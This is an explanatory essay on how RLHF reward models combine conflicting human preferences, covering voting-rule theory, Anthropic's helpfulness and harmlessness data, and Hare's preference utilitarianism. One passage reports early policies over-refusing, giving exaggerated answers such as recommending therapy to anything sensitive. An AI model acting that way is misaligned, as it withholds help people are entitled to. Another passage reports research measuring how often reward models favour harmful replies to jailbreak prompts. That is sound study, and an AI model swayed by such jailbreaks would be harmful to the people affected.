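# Conflicting Rational Preferences in Reward Models: Resolve Them or Preserve Them?

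## How comparisons become a reward model, and how rational desires conflict

A reward model is a learned function that gives each of an AI system's answers a single number, meant to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The method is useful because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one.

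The picks conflict, often without anyone having made a mistake. Different people want different things, and one person can want two incompatible things or say they want one thing and choose another. Whoever builds the reward model has to resolve these conflicts or find a way to preserve them, and preserving them is hard when the model gives each answer a single number.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this tension to RLHF's origins in different fields. The idea of putting preferences on a scale runs from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham, who thought everything in life could be weighed, to Frank Ramsey's work on probability, published in 1931. The methods for maximising a score came from control engineering, where an engineer can state the goal outright, such as using the least energy. Researchers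 applied RLHF to control problems in 2017 and to language models by 2019. The optimisation methods stayed much the same, even though language tasks usually have no such goal to state.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of a comparison with no right answer. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets with a moral about the size of the heart (A). The other wrote looser verse about a three-second memory and the hope of fresh flakes (B). Suppose a rater, a person who compares two answers and marks the better one, chooses A. The developer then stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

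Suppose 100 raters compare the two poems and 75 choose A. To turn such counts into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here r(A) is the reward of A, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. Adding ten points to both poems' rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap between them. A probability of 75% requires e raised to the power of the gap to equal 3, so the gap is log 3, or about 1.10.

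Training finds that gap by minimising a penalty, the logistic loss, summed over all the stored comparisons:

$$L = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))}\right)$$

The loss on a comparison is small when the preferred answer already has a much higher reward, and large when it has a lower one. For the goldfish poems, widening the gap in favour of A lowers the loss on 75 comparisons and raises it on the other 25. These effects balance when the gap is log 3, where the average loss per comparison is 0.56, down from 0.69 when the rewards are equal. The average can't go lower because the raters disagree, and no single pair of rewards can fit all their choices.

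A real reward model is a neural network that computes rewards from the text rather than storing a separate number for each poem, so what it learns from one comparison also shifts the scores of other answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has to generalise to answers, prompts and people missing from the comparison data. The survey looks at reward models through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions.

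The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. In the classical version, the policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer drawn from the policy, and π_base the model before this stage of training. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how cheap that drift is. If training reaches the exact optimum, each answer ends up with its starting probability multiplied by e to the power of β times its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

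If a policy can write only these two poems and starts out equally likely to write either, then after training the odds of A against B are 3 to the power of β. With β at 1, the policy writes A 75% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 2, it writes A 90% of the time. With β at 5, it writes A 99.6% of the time and almost never writes B, even though a quarter of the raters preferred B. Halpern and colleagues warn that, in general, a large β can turn aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model into large errors in the policy.

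The gap of log 3 also does not show what kind of disagreement produced it. It could come from 75 people who love couplets and 25 who cannot stand them, or from 100 people who all find the choice close and would each pick A three times in four. Both cases give the same expected data and therefore the same reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that when the split is even, single comparisons cannot distinguish a population that does not care from one with strong and opposite views.

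### What developers train on now

Large developers still use human comparisons, though no longer as the only source of reward. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the inputs to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Google (2026) listed it again in July in its EU training summary for that family of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

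OpenAI's use of comparisons is harder to determine. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from other models, and material that vendors and experienced professionals made for training. It does not mention comparisons, but the form deals mainly with where data came from, so the omission is little evidence either way. In its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI reports alignment improvements ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

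Developers also use sources of reward other than comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. The developers of Mellum 2, a language model released in 2026, use such checks instead of RLHF. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the reinforcement learning data has an unambiguous test of correctness, so they don't need a separate reward model, whose noise could dominate training. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model score each answer against it. Anthropic also works from a written statement of the values it wants its models to have, *Claude's constitution*, which according to its own text plays "a crucial role" in training.

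Checkable answers resolve some conflicts but not all. Two people who disagree about whether a program passes its tests can settle the question by running them. But as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, verifying correctness does not settle what to reward or by how much, and a developer may also care about style, consistency or length. A rubric helps by making the competing criteria visible, but the developer still combines the scores into one number, and someone has to choose the weights.

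### Desires, preferences and two senses of "rational"

A desire is an attitude towards one state of affairs, while a preference ranks one option over another. A nurse coming off a week of night shifts wants to sleep in on Saturday, but she also wants to watch her son's football match, which starts at nine. If she prefers, all things considered, to go to the match, she cannot at the same time prefer to stay in bed without contradicting herself. She can have both desires without contradiction, though, and she still wants to sleep in when she sets the alarm.

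Comparisons record preferences, or something close to them, but not the desires behind them. A rater may want an answer to be both short and complete, and her click shows which desire prevailed this time but not that the two conflicted. Lambert describes preference modelling as, at best, compressing many dimensions into a single number. Lambert also separates choice ("what do I want?") from preference ("is X better than Y?"), and a rater might be answering either question. For example, a rater comparing two poems about a goldfish might choose the one she would enjoy receiving while thinking the other is better verse.

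People who call conflicting preferences "individually rational" can mean two things. One is that each person's preferences are coherent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a foundation of decision theory, shows that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of this kind, outcomes can be assigned utilities so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Lambert describes the theorem as what permits designers, in theory, to turn preferences into a numerical function. But the theorem applies to a single agent. Even if a hundred raters each meet the conditions, their combined preferences may not, and a majority can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

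In the other sense, a single desire is rational when good reasons support it. Both of the nurse's desires meet this standard, because she is exhausted and her son has asked her to come. Examining each desire on its own, however carefully, neither shows how to rank them nor makes them compatible. A person can therefore have only reasonable desires and still have no settled order among them.

A group's preferences can be incoherent even when each member's are coherent, and a person's desires can be incoherent even when there are good reasons for each one. Some disagreement has no rational basis. Raters misread answers and get tired, their preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, and the way a screen displays the options influences what they choose. Standard methods, as Halpern and colleagues describe them, treat all conflict as noise around a judgment that everyone shares.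 That assumption is fair when the prompt asks who the president of the United States is, but poor for goldfish poems. The stored comparison looks the same in both cases, so a developer needs other information to tell error from real conflict.

### Three kinds of conflict

Some conflicts are between people. Two flatmates share one thermostat; one is comfortable at 18 degrees and the other at 22. Each ranks temperatures consistently and could defend that ranking. They already agree on the facts about the flat, so more evidence about it will not resolve the conflict.

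Other conflicts lie within one person's comparisons. Suppose a renter chooses the larger of two flats when the rents are close and the cheaper one when they are far apart. She sees a small flat at £1,000 a month, a medium one at £1,100 and a large one at £1,200. She prefers the large flat to the medium one and the medium to the small, since each step costs only £100. But she prefers the small flat to the large one, because £200 is too much extra. She has a sensible reason for each preference, but together they form a cycle, which no assignment of one number per flat can reproduce.

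The remaining kind of conflict is between what a person says they want and what they choose. A man tells his partner that he wants to be asleep by eleven, but on most nights he starts another episode at half past ten. His stated preference is for sleep, and his revealed preference, the one his behaviour suggests, is for television. These facts don't show which preference is the real one, because he may be weak-willed in front of the screen, or he may be repeating a resolution he thinks he ought to have. Designers of recommendation systems faced this problem years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work on whether a system should respond to stated or revealed preferences.

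### Resolving and preserving

Resolving a conflict means settling on one ordering or one answer, while preserving it means keeping a record of both sides that can still affect what the system does. A compromise is therefore a resolution. Flatmates who fix the thermostat at 20 degrees have settled on one answer, even though neither got their way. If they programme it for 18 on some evenings and 22 on others, they have preserved the conflict, because both wishes still affect the temperature. Keeping a file of old votes doesn't preserve a conflict if no later step uses the file.

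Developers can do either at four places.

| Place | A way to resolve | A way to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Replace the raters' votes with the majority's choice | Keep every vote, and who cast it |
| Fitting the reward | Fit one number per answer | Fit several reward models, or model the share of raters behind each comparison |
| Training the policy | Push hard towards the highest reward | Keep some probability on answers that different people favour |
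| Answering a user | Recommend one thing | Set out both sides, or ask what the user wants |

Many prominent systems resolve conflicts early. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often reduce the votes on a comparison to the majority's choice before fitting a reward model, and discard the split as noise. For the goldfish poems, this turns a 75 to 25 split into 100 to 0. The best-fitting reward gap then grows from log 3 to infinity, so training pushes the two rewards apart until something else stops it. In the same survey, Halpern and colleagues describe ways to keep more information about disagreement with little extra data. Under mild conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to identify the types of rater and their proportions, while one is not. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

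Fitting one reward does not always erase the disagreement. With two answers, anyone who knows the gap between their rewards can recover the 75%, but not who the minority were or why they disagreed. With more answers, the rewards preserve less information about the disagreement, and in the ideal case they rank answers by their Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. How much of the disagreement survives in the policy depends on β. Even at β equal to 1, where a quarter of the poems are still of the looser kind, those poems go to readers at random, so a reader who dislikes couplets will usually get couplets.

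A developer who discards raters' votes when collecting data cannot recover them when fitting the reward model. The language model can still describe to users a disagreement that the reward model does not represent, because it was trained on a great deal of human argument before any rater compared its outputs. Whether it does so depends partly on whether later training rewarded answers that lay out both sides, and raters can disagree about whether to prefer such answers.

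## Helpfulness and harmlessness judgments pooled in one reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a data set that Anthropic built from two kinds of judgment. Paid crowdworkers talked with a language model and, at each turn, chose between two replies. In some conversations, they asked for help with whatever they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counted as the better one in training.

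Asking workers to judge helpfulness rather than harmlessness can reverse which reply they prefer. Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous, and one reply competently explains how to do it while the other declines. A worker judging helpfulness picks the explanation, and a worker judging harmlessness picks the refusal. Neither has made a mistake, and they could be the same person on different days. But a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons receives the conversation and the replies but not the instruction the worker followed.

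### What Anthropic found when it mixed the two

The core data set has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. So the data reflect ordinary disagreement and error as well as the difference in instructions.

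To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other, because the more helpful reply to a harmful request is usually the more harmful one. Training on both kinds removed most of the problem, especially for large models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion.

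Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to classify conversations by type and then score each type differently. A provocation usually looks different from a request for help with a cover letter, so a capable enough model can often infer which instruction the worker had. The two kinds of judgment then conflict inside the model only where the instruction is hard to infer.

Training on these rewards also led early policies to give the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame their data collection. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests, and because workers always picked the worse reply, the conversations rarely showed what an excellent response to a harmful request would look like. They partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts during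 reinforcement learning, and they recommended that others ask workers to pick the better reply.

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic replaced human judgments of harmlessness with those of an AI system applying written principles. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, and one reward model still learned from both kinds of judgment.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, returned to Anthropic's data a year later. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the worker's instruction or the rater's identity, income or tiredness.

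They trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then tested each model on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful. They measured how often each model scored the harmful reply higher and, separately, how often it matched human choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

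| Reward model | Training data | Favours the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
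| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but favoured the harmful reply to jailbreak prompts 25% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that pooling two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The model trained only on harmlessness judgments supports this conclusion. It favoured the harmful reply 3.7% of the time, which suggests that the data contain enough information to recognise these replies as bad. But that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so it may just have learned to favour refusals. Jailbreaks are also disguised, which makes it harder to infer from the prompt whether annotators were told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, and this could account for part of the 25%.

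### A spread of rewards for each answer

The last four rows of the table come from distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. Their reward model gives each answer a spread of possible rewards instead of one number. In the mean-and-variance version the spread is a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, and the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

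$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. (Here σ is a width, not the logistic function.) The categorical version replaces the bell curve with probabilities on a fixed list of reward levels. Both versions learn from the same comparisons as before, with no record of which instruction lay behind each one. The spread is meant to capture disagreement and not a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons.

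To detect hidden context across a whole data set, the researchers computed

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

The r² is the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between answers rather than the spread within each answer. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Pooling the data lowers r² in both versions, but the levels differ so much between versions that a single r² would be hard to interpret by itself.

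Detecting the conflict reduced the failures only when the researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1% point of its spread, a level that its reward should exceed 99 times in 100. When they used the average of the spread instead, both versions favoured the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. A harmful but competent reply has a high average and a wide spread, so its low end falls below that of a refusal. With the cautious 1% score, the categorical version favoured the harmful reply 13.4% of the time, about half the standard model's rate, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The experiment tested how reward models rank prepared replies, and it did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores.

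The spread preserves the conflict in the reward model, and the cautious score then resolves it against the answer that divides raters more. That policy is sensible for dangerous requests, but it would penalise any goldfish poem that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knows the instruction behind each comparison could instead train two reward models and combine them explicitly. Their method is for cases where nobody recorded the context, such as when raters read the same instructions differently.

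### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised case, an ordinary reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry to comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda scores. The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that each answer's reward can take any value independently of the others.

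The proof is short. Write P(y ≻ z) for the pooled preference, the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z. The logistic loss over all pairs is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

with σ again the logistic function. Now vary the reward of one answer, y, and hold the rest fixed. Each rival z contributes two terms that contain r(y), one for the raters who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the slopes of the two terms add up to

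$$-P(y \succ z)\,[1 - \sigma(r(y) - r(z))] + [1 - P(y \succ z)]\,\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$$

At the minimum, these slopes must sum to zero over all the rivals of y:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The left side is the average number of rivals that y beats under the fitted rewards. The right side is the average number it actually beats, which is its Borda score times the number of rivals. The fit therefore matches each answer's average win rate exactly, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

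One step remains. Add σ(0), which is one half, to both sides, so that the sum on the left runs over every answer including y itself. The left side is then f(r(y)), where

$$f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma(t - r(z))$$

is the same function for every answer. Since f always increases with t, a higher Borda score requires a higher reward, and a higher reward implies a higher Borda score. The argument needs a finite minimum, which can fail to exist when some answers never lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues cover that case by adding a small penalty on large rewards, and the ranking is unchanged.

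Halpern and colleagues trace the condition at the minimum to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. A similar link holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, warns that the link can fail to hold in practice, for example when developers oversample long or controversial answers or when different groups of raters judge different pairs.

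### An answer that wins every vote and comes second

Someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A gives the method in one line. Answer B adds a sentence of advice to test it on a hidden patch first. Answer C adds a page of warnings. Suppose 60% of raters want brevity and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% think the warning matters but don't want a page of it, so they rank them B, C, A.

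A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 40, which makes it the majority winner. B beats C unanimously. The Borda scores are

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

so B gets the highest reward. If C's reward is set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These rewards imply that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when in fact 60% do. Take C away and the fit has only one pair to match, so A wins with a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41.

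One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues write that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers. They also report the classic complaint that this can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The dependence on C is harder to defend. No sensible system would show C to anyone, and the raters' views of A and B are the same with or without it. C is in the data only because the language model happened to generate it while the developer was collecting comparisons.

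Raters can exploit this dependence too. If the 60% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's score drops to 0.4 and their favourite, A, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which matters most when raters know how a developer will use their choices.

### Strength of desire

Neither Borda scores nor majority votes reflect how much each person cares. The table below gives two sets of utilities, on a scale from 0 to 10, that produce the rankings in the jumper example.

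| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the 60% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1: the 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Case 1: welfare** | **6.0** | **9.4** | **2.0** |
| Case 2: the 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: the 40% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| **Case 2: welfare** | **9.2** | **4.6** | **3.6** |

In case 1, the people who like brevity hardly mind an extra sentence, and the others would be very sorry to ruin a jumper, so B is much better for welfare, the average of the raters' utilities. In case 2, the extra sentence greatly annoys the majority and the others barely care, so A is much better. If raters always pick the answer with the higher utility, the comparisons are identical in both cases. No method that uses only the comparisons can choose the better answer in both.

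Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed procedure always recovers the order of average utilities, even with unlimited comparisons. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant may depend on hearing about it. A reward model that learns from everyone's choices will steer the chatbot away from the subject.

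They also identify a case where the problem goes away. If people's utilities differ from the average only by random amounts that are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fit ranks answers by average utility. This assumption may be fair for raters who are merely tired, but it is a poor one for students with different incomes, because their differences concern one particular subject.

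In 2022, Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues used the marks only to discard the weakest preferences and then counted the rest equally. Using the marks more fully would have raised a new difficulty, because a preference that one worker calls "strong" may be one that another calls "slight". Giving more weight to intense desires may also not always be good. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether to maximise welfare at all is a moral question. Researchers have proved bounds on how much welfare a method can lose by working from comparisons alone.

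### Near-duplicate answers

Language models tend to produce the same answer in several wordings, and this also affects rewards. Suppose the developer's sample for the jumper question also contains three rewordings of B, and raters split evenly between B and each of them. A still beats every other answer by 60 to 40, so its Borda score stays at 0.6. B is now compared with five other answers, and its score falls from 0.7 to (0.4 + 1.0 + 3 × 0.5) / 5, or 0.58. A now gets the highest reward, although no rater has changed their mind.

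Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia and colleagues published in 2025. It gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so adding another rewording hardly changes the rewards. The developer has to choose how to measure similarity between answers, and that choice can be contentious. In the jumper example, someone could argue that A and B are themselves near-duplicates.

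### When every rater agrees and the reward model does not

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher reward. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit meets this standard when each rater's ranking is consistent, because the preferred answer then has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model computes every reward from shared parameters, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee can then fail. The proof covers linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. For Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar losses, there are cases in which the best-fitting weights reverse a unanimous preference.

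*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens with a small example, given here with numbers added. A single rater cares about two features, detail and politeness, and gives politeness twice the weight of detail.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Rater's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
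| Polite | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She prefers the detailed answer to the polite one and the polite one to the plain one. Training sets the reward model's own weights for the two features, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1, so more weight on one feature means less on the other. Two of her three comparisons involve a large difference in detail. The third, between the polite and plain answers, involves tiny differences, so getting it wrong adds little to the training loss. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail and ranks the plain answer above the polite one, even though she is the only rater and prefers the polite one.

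When several raters disagree about a pair of answers, a large gap between the two rewards is badly wrong for some of them, so the loss penalises it. Their disagreements therefore limit the weights just as an imposed limit would, and the model can fit other pairs poorly even when all the raters agree on them.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to principles as well as people. They treat helpfulness and harmlessness as two voters and note that an answer could receive a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. This can happen even with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. For linear rewards, under suitable assumptions, the failure disappears when the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly across all directions,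 so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest choosing the comparison data with this in mind. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents an algorithm for fitting linear rewards that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry fit.

These proofs show that the failure is possible but don't show that it is common. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, and Halpern and colleagues regard the linear model as a convenient special case. Large groups of raters also rarely all agree. But two or three written principles can easily agree, so the result may matter more for developers who train on principles.

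### Majority labels and a defence of standard practice

Many developers take the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the rewards, which changes the voting rule. Every pooled preference becomes 0 or 1, so an answer's average win rate is the fraction of its rivals that it beats by majority. Ranking answers by how many rivals they beat by majority is called the Copeland rule. In the jumper example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first, and it stays first if C is removed. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. In case 1 of the utilities above, fitting to majority labels gives the higher reward to the answer that is worse for welfare.

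Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use this rule to defend standard practice. They ask why RLHF works so well if it violates so many principles of voting, and answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If exactly one rater judges each pair, every pooled preference is already 0 or 1, and the ordinary fit follows the Copeland rule without anyone intending it. They prove that the fit then ranks the majority winner first if the data contain one, and reproduces the full majority ranking if there is one. The proof holds even when different raters judge different pairs and their choices form cycles.

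Some failures remain, such as when the labels on three answers form a cycle. All three rewards are then equal, even though no pair has conflicting labels. For developers who collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the majority label on each pair first. They prove that with complete rankings and unrestricted rewards, this satisfies unanimity as well as the majority criteria. Ge and colleagues showed that with linear rewards, any rule based only on majorities must sometimes overrule a unanimous group.

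The defence also depends on whose majority is meant. With one label per pair, the "majority" is a single rater. If the developer draws a rater at random for each pair in the jumper example, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority criteria "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labelling. The agreement may also disappear when the reward model is trained on many prompts. Across thousands of similar questions, each with its own randomly chosen raters, about 60% of the labels will favour the short answer over the one with a brief warning. If the model treats the questions as alike, it will fit the original percentages, and B will again get the highest reward.

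## Hare's bicycle and the case for summing desires across people

The examples so far used people's average utility to compare answers, without giving a reason to add up what different people want. Two well-known arguments for doing so come from R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, who argued from the meaning of "ought", and the economist John Harsanyi, who argued from the theory of rational choice under risk.

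Hare's example, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), is a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. The driver would have to move it, and the owner has a mild aversion to that. Hare defended preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, weighted by their strength. On this view the driver should move the bicycle if his desire for the space is stronger than the owner's desire to have it left alone. Hare thought that anyone who knew the facts and reasoned morally would reach the same answer, in these steps:

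1. If the driver judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he must make the same judgment about any exactly similar situation. That includes one in which he is the owner, with the owner's character and desires.
2. To judge that situation, he has to know what the owner's desire is like. If he fully knows this, he acquires an equally strong desire that nobody move the bicycle in the situation where he is the owner.
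3. Both desires are now his own. He can settle the matter as he would if the bicycle belonged to him and was a nuisance to move, but it was a much greater nuisance not to park. The stronger desire wins.
4. If more people are involved, he imagines being each of them and weighs all the desires he has acquired.

### Whether knowing a desire means sharing it

In a 1988 essay, the philosopher Allan Gibbard named the principle behind the second step Conditional Reflection. The driver's new desire is only about what should happen if he were the owner, so the principle doesn't require him to want the actual bicycle left alone. Hare thought the meaning of "I" made the principle true, because to think of someone as "I", even in an imagined case, is partly to take that person's side.

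Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives a counterexample. A man may know that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, but not now want himself to cause pain in that case, because he regards the desire as corrupt. Rabinowicz suggests qualifying the principle, and perhaps treating it as a standard for ideally self-confident people rather than a truth about words.

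The counterexample doesn't affect the bicycle case, since wanting people to leave one's property alone isn't corrupt. But if the driver takes on only the desires he approves of, he is using his own values to decide which of other people's desires count, and Hare had hoped to rely on logic and facts alone.

A similar principle about beliefs has a stronger defence. Bas van Fraassen showed that people who break it can be led to accept bets that lose them money whatever happens. That argument works only if the imagined situation has some chance of being real. The driver cannot turn out to be the owner, so, as Rabinowicz acknowledges, nobody can set up such a bet against the driver.

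### Whether the two desires conflict

G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989) found a gap in the third step. The driver's original desire is about the actual street, and his acquired desire is about an imaginary street where he owns the bicycle. Moving the actual bicycle satisfies the first desire without frustrating the second. Similarly, someone who wants an umbrella on wet days but not on dry days has no conflict to settle.

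Hare's answer depends on the first step. A moral judgment has to be the same for both situations, so the driver tries extending each desire to cover both and keeps the stronger one. This works for two people but can fail for three. In Rabinowicz's example, a lecturer prefers cycling to the office over driving, with strength 4. Two students are waiting there and want him to drive because it's faster, with strengths 3 and 2. Under preference utilitarianism, he should drive, because 4 − 3 − 2 is less than zero. But when he extends his desire to cycle to each student's position in turn, he compares it with only one opposing desire at a time, and it is stronger than each.

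Persson suggested that the lecturer should pretend to have an equal chance of being any of the three. His expected satisfaction from cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he drives. But the lecturer knows who he is, and Hare wanted moral reasoning to use all the available facts. Rabinowicz adds that the lecturer would not really accept a conclusion drawn from premises he only pretends to accept.

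In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to do without the pretence. They wrote the lecturer's attitudes to cycling in the three situations as (4, −3, −2). A moral judgment needs the same number x in all three places, and they proposed that he should change his attitudes as little as possible to get there. With ordinary straight-line distance, he minimises

$$(4-x)^2 + (-3-x)^2 + (-2-x)^2$$

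Setting the slope to zero gives x = −1/3, which is the average and therefore the utilitarian verdict. Other measures of change give different verdicts. The table adds a second case, in which one person strongly wants to cycle and two others mildly object.

| What he minimises | Value of x | Strengths 4, −3, −2 | Strengths 9, −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | The average | −1/3: drive | 2 1/3: cycle |
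| Sum of the sizes of the changes | The median | −2: drive | −1: drive |
| Largest single change | Midpoint of the extremes | 1/2: cycle | 4: cycle |

When an odd number of people all have a view, the median has the same sign as the majority's view, so the second row amounts to majority voting. Choosing a measure of change therefore means choosing between majority rule and utilitarianism, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. Rabinowicz also admits that the first row is puzzling. Squaring gives extra weight to large departures from any one person's wishes, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't have, yet it produces the utilitarian answer.

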